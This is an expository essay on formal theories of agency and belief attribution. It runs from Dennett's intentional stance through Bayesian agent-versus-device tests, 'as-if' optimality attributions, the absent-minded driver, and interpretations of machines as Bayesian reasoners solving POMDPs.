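Someone who takes the design stance ignores a thing's physical details and assumes that it will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, that prediction fails, and we have to use physics to predict what the clock will do.

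To take the intentional stance, we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its purpose and its place in the world, and predict that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. Dennett's rule is to attribute to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. He allows false beliefs, but each needs an explanation, which usually rests on true beliefs. For example, a man may wrongly believe there is a snake on the next barstool because he correctly believes that he seems to see one.

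The strategy works on people almost all the time and on most other mammals most of the time. Dennett also applies it to clams, chess computers, apple trees and, like McCarthy, thermostats. He says that where storms come late in spring, growers should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has arrived. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one.

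Dennett defines a believer as a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. The definition would be far too loose if it counted lightning as a believer, and lightning seems to be excluded mainly by the word "voluminously". Once we know that lightning "wants" to reach the ground, there is little else to predict about it. If we know that a woman believes her train leaves at six, we can predict when she will leave her office, what she will say if someone invites her for a drink and how she will react to a traffic jam. But Dennett gives no number of predictions at which a system becomes a believer, and the thermostat is near the bottom of the scale.

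### Whether belief depends on the observer

Dennett claims that belief is perfectly objective, but that only someone who adopts the intentional stance can discern it. His view sits between two others. One treats having a belief like having a virus, as a fact about a person's insides that an observer can only guess at. The other treats it like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the interests of the person asking. To make his claim plausible, Dennett imagines that astrology correctly predicted what some people would do. Those people would be "astrological systems", and it would be a fact about them that astrology worked, even if nobody could explain why.

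One objection is that whether a strategy is worth using depends on who is using it. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage in which Dennett considers Martians who are superb physicists. They see people on the stock exchange only as swarms of particles, yet they can predict the Dow Jones index's closing value days in advance without needing to attribute beliefs to the brokers. If a believer is something we must treat as a believer to predict its behavior, then the brokers are believers only for observers as limited as we are.

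Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing something. *Real Patterns* (1991) explains what this might be, using six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program printed five black bars in each picture, with more random noise in some than in others. One can transmit any of them by stating the colour of each dot in turn, which takes 900 bits. When there is little noise, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. The list gets longer as the noise increases, and for the noisiest picture this method saves nothing.

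Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He answers the objection with the last clause. Chess experts see patterns on a board that novices miss, and creatures with other senses might see patterns that we miss, but the patterns were already there. The Martians could predict every particle and still fail to notice that a few beliefs and desires summarise what huge numbers of particles will do.

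He calls this position mild realism and compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are abstract but useful in describing real forces. He contrasts these with the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost, a point that is just as well defined but useless.

The reply shows that the existence of a short description doesn't depend on any particular observer, but not that the description has to mention beliefs. A thermostat's behaviour is highly compressible, but "the heater is on when the sensor is cold" compresses it about as well as a description of what the thermostat thinks. Some data also have several efficient descriptions, and by Dennett's criterion, each of these describes a real pattern. To decide whether something is a believer, one would have to compare descriptions that mention beliefs and goals with descriptions that do not.

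### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. An observer has a record of a system's inputs and outputs and considers two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" explanation is a goal and the assumption that the system usually does what best achieves it. The observer gives each kind a prior probability of 1/2 and applies Bayes' rule.

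Let $M_d$ be the probability of the recorded outputs, given the inputs, averaged over all the devices under consideration, and let $M_g$ be the same average over all the agents. Since the prior probabilities are equal, they cancel, and

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{record}) = \frac{M_g}{M_d + M_g}.$$

Three cases from Dennett's writings illustrate when it helps to describe a system by its goals. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The program AlphaGo contained a neural network that could play Go well by reacting to the board, without searching ahead. Describing that network as a device would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary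 numbers, whereas its goal of winning at Go is easy to state.

Orseau and colleagues used a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter chooses its path. Each device responds only to what is in the square ahead and the direction of the last move. Six things can be ahead and there are four directions, so a device has a favoured move for each of 24 situations. This gives $4^{24}$, or about 280 trillion, possible rules. Each agent has one of only four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon. Both devices and agents can make mistakes, and the calculation averages over how often they do.

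The table gives the results for six paths. The scores are the negative natural logarithms of $M_d$ and $M_g$, so a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Device score | Agent score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | 0.00 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 1.00 |
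| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | 1.00 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then changes course for the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | 1.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 0.08 |

On the direct path to the magenta balloon, the difference in scores is 6.85, so the path is about 940 times as probable on the agent hypothesis, and the probability of a device is about 0.001. The slow route to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence of an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching this balloon makes up for the wasted steps. Neither hypothesis fits the random path well, but the device hypothesis fits slightly better.

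The path that changes course shows how much the verdict depends on the observer's assumptions. For that path, Orseau and colleagues used agents that can switch goals, with a probability of $1/(t+1)$ of switching at step $t$. If each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the same path would have an agent score of 92.1 instead of 30.3, and the triangle would count as a device.

The choice of goals matters in the same way. Orseau and colleagues think that describing the wall-following triangle as wanting to avoid the walls loses its appeal once we notice how simple its reactive rule is. They may be right, but the calculation couldn't have shown it, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals. The devices are also rather short-sighted. A device that could react to its position in the grid could learn to take the direct route to the magenta balloon, although it would have to learn about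 many more situations.

Orseau and colleagues also consider letting the devices include every possible computer program, with shorter programs more probable. This would remove the arbitrary limit on devices, but one of the programs is a general planner, which takes a goal and works out the best actions. The planner together with a goal is itself a device, so the agent explanation can never be ahead by more than the length of the planner. If the observer also penalises programs that take a long time to run, everything may start to look like an agent, because the penalty applies to the devices' planning but not to the agents'. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by counting the length of a goal twice, but this correction is hard to justify except by its results.

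"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" defines agency relative to an observer. This is a more modest claim than Dennett's because it gives up the idea that there is a single fact about whether something is an agent.

### When an attribution is permissible

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which attributions of beliefs and goals are consistent with a system's behaviour, leaving aside which explanation is better. They call this the "as-if" approach. They remain neutral on whether a thermostat is really an agent, but think a theory should explain in what sense it behaves like one.

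They assume that the observer knows the system's whole policy, which gives the probabilities of its next output after every possible history. Orseau and colleagues' observer knows much less, because it has only a record of what the system did in the situations it met.

The observer then imagines an environment that takes the system's outputs as its inputs and produces what the system senses. At each step, the environment also produces a signal, either "success" or "no success", which the system never receives. According to the observer, the system's goal is to make success happen at least once, so further successes add nothing.

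Let $S(\pi,\varepsilon)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ achieves at least one success in the imagined environment $\varepsilon$. The attribution is permissible if $\pi$ is optimal, meaning that for every other policy $\pi'$,

$$S(\pi',\varepsilon) \leq S(\pi,\varepsilon).$$

In that case, we can consistently say that the system believes it is in $\varepsilon$ and is doing its best to succeed there. The imagined environment represents the belief and the goal together, and it can be completely unlike the system's actual surroundings. This makes the problem harder than typical inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers know the environment and infer only the goal.

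For example, a toy car turns left or right, detects a low or high beep, and then turns left or right again. Its policy is to turn left first, then left again after a low beep or right after a high one. The observer considers two imagined worlds, and in both, each beep has a probability of 1/2.

In the indifferent world, a hidden coin toss at the end decides whether the car succeeds, regardless of what it did. In the exacting world, the car succeeds only if it makes exactly the turns its policy prescribes.

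| Policy | Success in the indifferent world | Success in the exacting world |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left after a low beep and right after a high one | 1/2 | 1 |
| Left, then left after either beep | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Right, then anything | 1/2 | 0 |
| Toss a coin for the first turn, then respond to the beep like the first policy | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every policy is optimal in the indifferent world because no policy can do better than 1/2. The observer can therefore say of any system, whether the car, a stone or a gas, that it believes it cannot influence its success. Abel and colleagues make essentially the same point when they note that a reward of zero fits any behaviour.

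Requiring an attribution to fit the system's policy and no other might avoid this. McGregor and colleagues say that an environment "specifies" a policy if that policy alone is optimal in it. The exacting world specifies the car's policy, because any deviation lowers the chance of success. Both beeps have to be possible, because if the high beep never came, a car with the wrong response to it would do just as well.

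The same construction works for any deterministic system, which McGregor and colleagues define as one that always gives the same output after the same history. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* proves this for systems that run forever. In the imagined environment, the system has a 3/4 chance of success at every step until it makes a wrong move, after which it can no longer succeed. A system that always makes the right moves is certain to succeed eventually, but one that makes its first mistake on its third move has a $(1/4)^3$, or 1 in 64, chance of never succeeding. The chance of success at each step has to be less than 1, because once success was certain, the system could do anything without reducing its score.

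A system that behaves randomly can never be the only optimal one. A car that tosses a coin to choose its first turn is a mixture of two deterministic cars. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so it either does worse than the better of the two or ties with both. The systems that a belief and a goal can uniquely specify are therefore exactly the deterministic ones.

This line is strange because it separates a stone that never does anything from a bacterium that tumbles in random directions. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because if agents are systems whose behaviour is optimal for some goal and some set of beliefs, then no special feature of their behaviour will identify them. They mention Orseau and colleagues' method as one that will have to overcome this challenge.

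### Updating as if success had not occurred

An attribution is of little use unless the observer can update it at each step instead of inventing a new one. McGregor and colleagues prove that this is possible. If a system behaves optimally in an imagined environment, then after each exchange it will behave optimally in an updated version of that environment. The update resembles applying Bayes' rule to the pond probe's reports, but it also assumes that success has not yet occurred.

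They show why with an example. On the first step, a system succeeds with probability 0.9 and enters environment $X$. Otherwise it fails and enters environment $Y$. It cannot tell which environment it is in. Action $A$ would bring a second success in $X$, while action $B$ would bring a first success in $Y$.

The system should choose $B$, even though an observer who applied Bayes' rule to what it has sensed would say that it is probably in $X$ and might expect it to choose $A$. If it is in $X$, it has already succeeded and its action makes no difference, but if it is in $Y$, only $B$ will help. Choosing $B$ brings its overall chance of at least one success to 1, while choosing $A$ leaves it at 0.9.

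An observer may therefore say that, after the first step, the system is certain it is in $Y$, although it is in $X$ nine times out of ten. McGregor and colleagues call this way of updating "value-laden filtering". Filtering usually means keeping track of something hidden that changes over time. This version is value-laden because the beliefs attributed to the system depend on its goals.

It is odd to call this a belief, because a person in the same position would not become convinced that she was in $Y$. She would probably think that she was in $X$ and might as well act as though she were in $Y$. McGregor and colleagues' framework can accommodate this thought too. The observer can always replace the imagined environment with one that is the same except that success occurs at most once. This changes no policy's chance of success, and the attributed belief then follows the ordinary version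 of Bayes' rule. In the example, a second success would no longer be possible in $X$, so the system could believe that it was probably in $X$ and still have every reason to choose $B$.

The observer therefore has two permissible descriptions of the same behaviour, one with a confident false belief and one with a reasonable estimate, and nothing the system does could favour either. McGregor and colleagues link this to a familiar difficulty in decision theory: a person's choices reveal what she wants only if we know what she believes, and vice versa. Their framework also cannot separate beliefs that differ only in how they present the same fact. It treats the belief that a jar holds seven biscuits as identical to the belief that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, so it could not represent the distinctions between Zeus and Jupiter that Davidson thought essential to belief.

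### The absent-minded driver

The results so far assume that a system can use any policy, including one that requires unlimited memory. McGregor and colleagues represent the limits of real systems by comparing a policy only with others under the same limits. They illustrate the difference with the absent-minded driver, a problem that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 1997.

Suppose a driver's route has two exits that look the same. If he takes the first, he can't get home. If he takes the second, he will get home, and if he passes both, he has a 1/4 chance of getting home. He can't remember whether he has already passed an exit, so he has to follow the same rule at each.

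If he always exits, he leaves at the first exit and never gets home. If he always continues, he gets home with a probability of 1/4. Now let him continue with probability $p$ at each exit. He reaches the second exit and takes it with probability $p(1-p)$, and he passes both with probability $p^2$, so his chance of getting home is

$$p(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{4}p^2 = p - \tfrac{3}{4}p^2.$$

This is highest when $p = 2/3$, which gives

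$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times \tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

The forgetful driver's random policy does better than either fixed rule and better than randomising with any other value of $p$, so it is the single best policy for a driver with no memory.

The earlier argument about averages fails here because the driver tosses a new coin at each exit. If he tossed a coin once before leaving and stuck to the result, he would either always exit or always continue, and on average he could not do better than 1/4. But he would have to remember the result. Tossing a new coin at each exit requires no memory, and it is the only way he can behave differently at two places that he can't tell apart.

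*Formalising the intentional stance 2* uses a slightly different version, with infinitely many exits, of which only the second leads to success. A forgetful driver does best by continuing past each exit with probability 1/2, which gives a 1/4 chance of success.

The beliefs that the observer attributes to the driver do not update properly. Once he has passed the first exit, an updated belief would place him at the second, where the best policy is to leave. He keeps tossing his coin because nothing in him has changed. The observer can still describe him as solving the two-exit problem as well as a forgetful driver can, but not as learning where he is.

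This failure is due to the lack of memory, not the randomness. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* also describes a deterministic machine that has a fixed number of memory states and must make one special move at the start, then repeat whatever signal it last received. The special move uses a memory state that the machine would later need for copying, so the best machine of that size keeps making errors that a machine built only to copy would avoid.

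Memory limits also make the conclusion about bacteria less strange. A bacterium's random tumbling could be the only optimal policy available to something that cannot steer and remembers very little. Whether it is depends on the bacterium and on how the observer defines its limits.

### What would make the attribution informative

If an agent must have beliefs, but having beliefs means only that some attribution of them is permissible, the requirement excludes nothing. If the attribution must also uniquely specify the system's behaviour, the requirement excludes systems that behave randomly, which was not the intention. McGregor and colleagues agree that their framework is incomplete. It does not rank attributions, and they suspect it will rarely be fruitful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does or fail. They think bounded rationality, which takes limits like the driver's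 into account, may provide the answer.

The most promising addition is Dennett's idea that an observer should attribute beliefs and goals to a system only if doing so makes its behavior easier to predict. This rules out both trivial worlds, for different reasons. The indifferent world is short to describe but useless for prediction. In Orseau and colleagues' calculation, an agent with several equally good actions chooses among them with equal probability, so an observer who imagined that the toy car lived in the indifferent world could only guess each turn. With the exacting world, the observer can predict every turn, but only by specifying which turns are right, which already describes the car completely as a device. Adding beliefs and goals makes this description longer without improving the predictions.

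A good attribution avoids both faults. An observer who says that the triangle is going to the magenta balloon only has to pick one of four balloons, and that choice, together with the map of the walls, predicts most of the triangle's moves. The no-go theorem doesn't rule out this kind of test, because it concerns whether an attribution exists, not how much information it takes to state.

Measuring the observer's effort remains a problem because the result depends on the language in which the observer writes the descriptions and on whether planning counts as effort. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) tries to make Dennett's view more firmly realist by assessing how hard it is to interpret a physical system as having a particular pattern. It argues that if the pattern is really there, a short program can compute the interpretation. This test considers how much work the interpreter has to do instead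 of how useful the pattern is, and it would presumably count against far-fetched readings of a stone. But a program that is short in one language may be longer in another, so the verdict on borderline cases like the thermostat could still depend on the choice of language.

Another possible condition is that the imagined environment should resemble the real one. Dennett's method requires this, since it starts from the truths that a system's experience has made available. Nothing in a thermostat's experience would lead it to believe in a world that punishes every deviation from its wiring. McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave out the real environment to study every consistent attribution, including those in which the system is badly mistaken about where it is. That reason does not apply to defining agency. A definition could require the resemblance as long as it allowed for ordinary mistakes,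 as Dennett does when he asks for an explanation of each false belief.

Even with these additions, prediction may identify systems that have goals more reliably than systems that have beliefs. The agents in Orseau and colleagues' experiments all know the map, so apart from occasional errors they differ only in their goals. Their general theory allows an agent to be uncertain about its environment and to learn, but their experiments did not test this. Testing whether attributing beliefs improves prediction would require comparing a model of an agent that knows the truth with a model of one that may be wrong. If someone removes a sofa and a robotic vacuum cleaner keeps steering around the place where it stood, an outdated map of the room predicts the route better than the true map does. A single rule from current sensor readings to wheel speeds would also have trouble predicting the detour,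 since the empty patch of floor looks the same as the rest. Attributing beliefs to McCarthy's thermostat does not improve prediction in this way, because even with a candle under it, the temperature of its sensor is enough to predict what it will do.

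## Beliefs carried by a system's internal states

We can predict how a robotic vacuum cleaner will steer around a missing sofa by assuming it has an outdated map, presumably because it has such a map in its memory. An engineer could open the casing, find that memory and watch it change as sensor readings arrived. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask how a system's internal states must change for us to consistently call them beliefs.

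An interpretation map assigns a belief state to each of a system's internal states. An observer can propose any map, but many fail because the system's transitions between states, which she cannot choose, would change the assigned beliefs in ways that the evidence does not justify.

### The consistency condition

Besides the map, an interpretation includes a model, which gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis about the world. In the simplest case, the hidden part of the world never changes. Suppose a machine in state $y$ receives the input $s$ and can then move to state $y'$. Virgo and colleagues require that, for every hypothesis $h$,

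$$\psi(h \mid y)\,\phi(s \mid h) = \psi_S(s \mid y)\,\psi(h \mid y').$$

Here $\psi(h \mid y)$ is the probability that the map assigns to $h$ when the machine is in state $y$, and $\phi(s \mid h)$ is the probability of the input if $h$ is true. The term $\psi_S(s \mid y)$ is the probability of the input averaged over the hypotheses. The equation is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by the probability of the input.

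The counter in the pond probe satisfies the equation. When a report of algae takes the count from 1 to 2, the left side is 0.8 × 0.8, and the right side is the overall probability of that report, 0.68, times 16/17. Both sides equal 0.64. Virgo and colleagues give an example that is almost the same machine, a counter that can carry beliefs about which of two biased coins is producing its inputs.

Suppose a simpler memory, which holds only the latest report, replaces the counter. An observer proposes that the probability of a rich pond is 0.8 after a report of algae and 0.2 after a report of "none". If the latest report was algae and another one arrives, the memory does not change, so the belief stays at 0.8. The left side of the equation is still 0.64, but the right side is 0.68 × 0.8, or 0.544. The map fails because two reports of algae are better evidence than one, but the memory is in the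 same state after one or two.

The same map meets the condition if the observer changes the model. Suppose she assumes that a current carries the probe into a new pond every minute, and that each pond is equally likely to be rich or poor. Earlier reports are then irrelevant, and a single report of algae always justifies a probability of 0.8. When the hidden state can change like this, the machine has to track it, which Virgo and colleagues call Bayesian filtering. The condition is much the same, except that Bayes' rule now applies to a forecast of the new hidden state.

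The observer could also keep the single pond and assume that the sensor is infallible. After one report of algae, the probe would be certain that the pond is rich, and further reports of algae would not change this belief. Virgo and colleagues would call a report of "none" "subjectively impossible", because the probe's belief gives it a probability of zero. Both sides of the equation are then zero whatever the machine does next, so it may move to any state, even at random. Virgo and colleagues compare this to logic, where anything follows from a contradiction, and suggest that a stricter definition could require sensible beliefs even after such a report.

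### What noise does to beliefs

The equation applies to every transition a machine can make, however improbable. If the same input could lead from one state to either of two others, both states must carry the same belief, unless the input was subjectively impossible. Virgo and colleagues show that if every input could take a finite machine from any state to any other, all its states must carry the same belief, so the only maps that satisfy the equation are trivial.

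This is a problem for real devices, because heat or stray radiation occasionally changes their memory. Suppose a counter with a thousand possible values has a one-in-a-trillion chance, at each step, of jumping to any other value. It would track the state of a pond extremely well, and an engineer would rely on it. But because the condition ignores how probable a transition is, this counter has no more beliefs than one that changes completely at random.

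Virgo and colleagues present the result as a sign that the condition is not trivial, since a machine must meet a fairly strong constraint before its states can carry different beliefs. They are right about that, but the constraint seems to be the wrong one, because whether a memory is reliable enough to carry beliefs should depend on how often it goes wrong.

### From reasoner to agent

Virgo and colleagues call a machine together with a chosen interpretation a reasoner. A reasoner may have beliefs about a pond, but it has no goal and takes no action. Biehl and Virgo add goals and actions using POMDPs, decision problems whose state is hidden and must be inferred from observations. A POMDP specifies how each action changes the hidden state, how likely each observation then is, and how much reward each action brings in each state.

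To solve a POMDP is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The best action depends on the past only through the current belief state $b$, and the value of being in that belief state satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(b) = \max_a \left[\, r(b,a) + \gamma \sum_s P(s \mid b,a)\, V(b_{a,s}) \right]$$

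Here $r(b,a)$ is the expected immediate reward of action $a$ given belief $b$, $P(s \mid b,a)$ is the probability of input $s$, and $b_{a,s}$ is the belief that Bayes' rule gives after that action and input. The optimal action maximizes the expression in brackets.

Biehl and Virgo say that a machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if it meets two conditions. Its states must carry beliefs that update consistently, allowing for the effects of its own actions, and in every state its output must be the optimal action for the belief that state carries. They propose to call the pair of machine and POMDP an agent, so a robot is strictly only one part of an agent, and the other part is a problem that we can consistently describe the robot as solving.

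The pond probe with its lamp meets this definition. A suitable POMDP gives a reward of 1 whenever the lamp is lit in a rich pond or dark in a poor one, and 0 otherwise. The lamp doesn't affect the pond, so the best action is always to light it if the pond is more likely rich than poor. The probe does this, since it lights its lamp when the count is above zero. At zero, the two actions are equally good, and the probe leaves the lamp dark. The rewards and hidden states are part of the interpretation, and the probe never observes either of them.

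### The machine built from Sondik's problem

The lamp is a simple case because the probe's output changes nothing. Biehl and Virgo's own example comes from a problem that Sondik published in 1978, in which actions change the hidden state. The problem has two hidden states, two actions and two inputs.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that state 1 stays state 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Chance that state 2 becomes state 1 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
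| Chance of input 1 if the new state is 1 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| Chance of input 1 if the new state is 2 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Reward in state 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward in state 2 | −4 | −3 |

The machine's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1. It gives output 1 if $m$ is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise. When the output is 2, the next value of $m$ is

$$\frac{9}{5} - \frac{72}{5m+60} \quad \text{after input 1, and} \quad \frac{12}{40-5m} - \frac{1}{5} \quad \text{after input 2.}$$

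Two similar formulas apply when the output is 1. Nothing in these formulas refers to probability, and an engineer who found them in a circuit might not know what they were for. If $m$ is 0.5, they give 0.648 after input 1 and 0.12 after input 2.

Biehl and Virgo interpret $m$ as the probability that the hidden state is 1. To check this, we can work out what Bayes' rule requires, starting from $m = 0.5$. The machine takes action 2. Before any input arrives, the probability that the new hidden state is 1 is

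$$0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{5} = 0.45,$$

which leaves 0.55 for state 2. If input 1 arrives, the probability of state 1 becomes

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.9}{0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.405}{0.625} = 0.648.$$

If input 2 arrives instead, it becomes

$$\frac{0.45 \times 0.1}{0.45 \times 0.1 + 0.55 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.045}{0.375} = 0.12.$$

Both values agree with the formulas. At 0.12, the machine is just above the threshold, so it takes action 2 again. A second input 2 lowers $m$ to about 0.1046, and the machine switches to action 1. From there, input 1 raises $m$ to about 0.23 and input 2 raises it to about 0.64, so the machine returns to action 2 in either case. Both inputs also raise $m$ above the threshold from any other value below it, so the machine never takes action 1 twice in a row.

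The beliefs are therefore consistent, but Biehl and Virgo don't prove that the actions are optimal and instead cite Sondik's article for that claim. The rewards they list seem to fit the machine better with the signs reversed. At $m = 0.5$, the average immediate reward is 0 for action 1 and −1.5 for action 2, yet the machine takes action 2. The title of Sondik's article refers to "discounted costs". If the numbers are costs, then over a single step action 2 has the lower cost at 0.5 and action 1 has the lower cost at 0.1, which matches how the machine switches between actions. None of this affects the beliefs, because they are updated without using the rewards.

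### Acting without an environment

To verify the interpretation of Sondik's machine, we needed its update rule, its output rule and an imagined problem. We did not need to know where the machine was or what produced its inputs, because its beliefs only have to be consistent, not true. A system that reasons correctly in one place may therefore draw the wrong conclusions in another.

A system can even be wrong about what kind of world it is in. Suppose a fault makes the pond probe's sensor alternate endlessly between "algae" and "none". The count then alternates between 1 and 0, so the probability of a rich pond alternates between 0.8 and 0.5. A person reading the log would soon notice the pattern. The probe never detects it, even though its beliefs follow Bayes' rule at every step, because on this interpretation it assumes that each report is independent of the last.

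Biehl and Virgo extend this independence to actions. If we removed the output from Sondik's machine, the number $m$ would still change by the same formulas, so we could still consistently interpret the machine as believing that it takes action 1 or action 2 and thereby changes the hidden state. Biehl and Virgo say that such "actions" remain "confined to the interpretation". The machine would no longer satisfy their definition of solving Sondik's problem, because the definition refers to outputs. It would satisfy the definition again if we restored the output, even if the output led to a wire connected to nothing.

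Here a criterion based on belief gives different results from one based on embodiment. The disconnected machine receives inputs but cannot disturb anything outside itself, so it isn't embodied even under the minimal definition that includes a granite outcrop. The probe that only lights its lamp is not an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition because its actions do not affect what it senses later, but Biehl and Virgo can call it an agent when they pair it with a suitable POMDP. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets the criteria for embodiment and self-maintenance regardless of what its internal states represent.

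The disconnected machine has something like the sense of embodiment that Miller requires, because its model of the world includes effects of its own actions. Miller would still say that it needs actual embodiment to have agency over the physical world. Biehl and Virgo could reply that an agent which fails to affect anything is still an agent, though an unsuccessful one, much as a person who pushes a locked door is still trying to open it. This is reasonable if the person has opened doors before, but harder to accept for a machine that has never been connected to anything, because only the observer's choice of model makes its outputs count as attempts to change the world.

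### Exactness and its costs

Biehl and Virgo say they made their assumptions for precision, not because they thought them realistic for living organisms. They do not claim that all agents are rational or that all agents have beliefs. They take the machine's boundary as given and ignore how the machine came to exist, which matters a great deal to Kenton and colleagues. Their definition also requires exact Bayesian updating, so it excludes approximate inference.

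Sondik's machine stores $m$ with unlimited precision. If it kept only one decimal place, input 2 would take $m$ from 0.5 to 0.1 instead of 0.12, and the machine would switch to action 1 a step too early. More decimal places would make such mistakes rare, but the beliefs would still be slightly wrong after most updates, so the proposed map would still fail. Many of the digital computers that Biehl and Virgo want to cover would fail the test under the interpretation their programmers intended, because they round.

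Animals are much further from the standard. A mouse that usually goes to the side where the cheese is more likely, but sometimes tries the other side out of habit, does not always take the optimal action in the obvious POMDP. An observer could look for a less obvious problem that the mouse solves perfectly, perhaps one in which the cheese moves around and checking the other side is useful. This may sometimes be the right explanation, but an observer who always looks for such a problem will never find that an animal has made a mistake.

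The definition restricts random behaviour. When the same input can lead a machine to several states, those states must carry the same belief (unless the input was subjectively impossible), and the output depends only on the belief. So a machine that solves a POMDP in Biehl and Virgo's sense cannot randomise its actions in response to inputs that it considers possible. A bacterium that tumbles at random moments is therefore not an agent under any interpretation in which its inputs are the sugar levels it senses and it considers all of them possible. Counting the molecular events that trigger each tumble as inputs too would avoid this, but it would be odd to require the bacterium to have beliefs about them.

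The natural remedy is to allow approximate beliefs. Virgo and colleagues expect similar consistency equations to exist for approximate filtering, and they mention the free energy principle, which already uses approximate inference, as one possible basis. A useful definition of approximate belief would have to limit errors over a whole history as well as at each step, because small errors can add up. Take the version of the pond probe's counter that stops at 3. When another report of algae arrives there, the belief stays at about 0.985 instead of rising to about 0.996, and every other update is exact. Now suppose the sensor reports algae ten times and then "none" four times. An unlimited counter would end at 6, which represents near certainty that the pond is rich. The limited one would end at −1, which represents a probability of only 0.2, even though no single update was off by much more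 than 0.01.

### Too many interpretations

In other respects, the definitions are very permissive. Every machine has a trivial interpretation, in which the imagined world has only one possible state and the machine is certain of it. McGregor and colleagues describe the conditions for a consistent interpretation as "relatively weak, at least in formal terms".

Virgo and colleagues describe a machine that can be interpreted in two different ways. It keeps separate counts of two kinds of input, which we can think of as heads and tails, and each count starts at 1. After three heads and one tail, the counts are 4 and 2. On one interpretation, the machine is estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias, and it now expects heads two-thirds of the time. On the other, it believes that the coin comes up heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and it uses only the difference between the counts.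 Three heads and one tail make 75% nine times as likely as 25%, so the machine gives 75% a probability of 0.9. The memory is the same in both cases, and no experiment on the machine's internal workings could show which of these beliefs it has.

A machine that records everything, such as a tape recorder that never erases its tape, has even more interpretations. For any model of the world, an observer can define a map that assigns to each possible tape the beliefs that Bayes' rule yields from its contents. This map passes automatically, because each new input lengthens the tape and the map assigns the updated beliefs to the longer tape. The recorder would believe whatever anyone could infer from its recordings, although it infers nothing itself. A language model that keeps the whole conversation in memory passes for the same reason, however badly it reasons about what it has read.

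Requiring optimal action does not solve this problem, even though a recorder does nothing with its supposed beliefs, because an observer can interpret any deterministic machine as acting optimally. The observer imagines a world containing an exact double of the machine, which always receives the same inputs, and sets the reward to 1 whenever the machine's output matches its double's and 0 otherwise. Each state of the machine then stands for the belief, held with certainty, that the double is in the same state. This belief is correct after every update and the machine's output always earns the reward, so a thermostat passes the test, as does a stone whose output never changes.

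This is the internal counterpart of McGregor and colleagues' exacting world, in which a system succeeds only if it does exactly what it was going to do anyway. Examining a system's internal states therefore does not remove the trivial attributions that are a problem for a purely behavioural approach. Together with the result about noise, this also means that the definition includes a perfectly reliable stone but excludes a robot with slightly unreliable output.

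We could reject these interpretations by requiring that the map be simple. The formula for the pond probe's count is short and works for every count, whereas a map from a tape to conclusions has to include all the reasoning. Virgo and colleagues mention in a note that we could also look at the broader context, where we might discover that a designer intended one interpretation or that evolution selected for it. If a designer built the two-count machine to identify one of two known coins, we would have a reason to prefer that reading. In an organism, the belief would depend on what its ancestors' internal states helped them to do. The definition would then depend on the actual environment again, because natural selection acts on what organisms do there.

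### Internal models in controllers

In control theory, a controller is a device that keeps something else in a desired condition, as a thermostat does. The internal model principle is a family of theorems about controllers and the real environment they act in. Under certain assumptions, these theorems establish that a controller that succeeds against a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever causes them. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) connects this principle to interpretation maps by showing that any system that has a model in this sense also has a consistent interpretation as a Bayesian reasoner.

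Suppose a timer with 24 positions controls a heater that has to offset a building's cooling at night. The state of the outside world is the hour of the week, which has 168 possible values. For the timer to be a model of the week, every hour of the week must correspond to one position of the timer, and every position must correspond to at least one hour. Also, if we move the world forward by an hour and then look up the matching position, we must get the same answer as if we had looked up the position first and then moved the timer forward by an hour.

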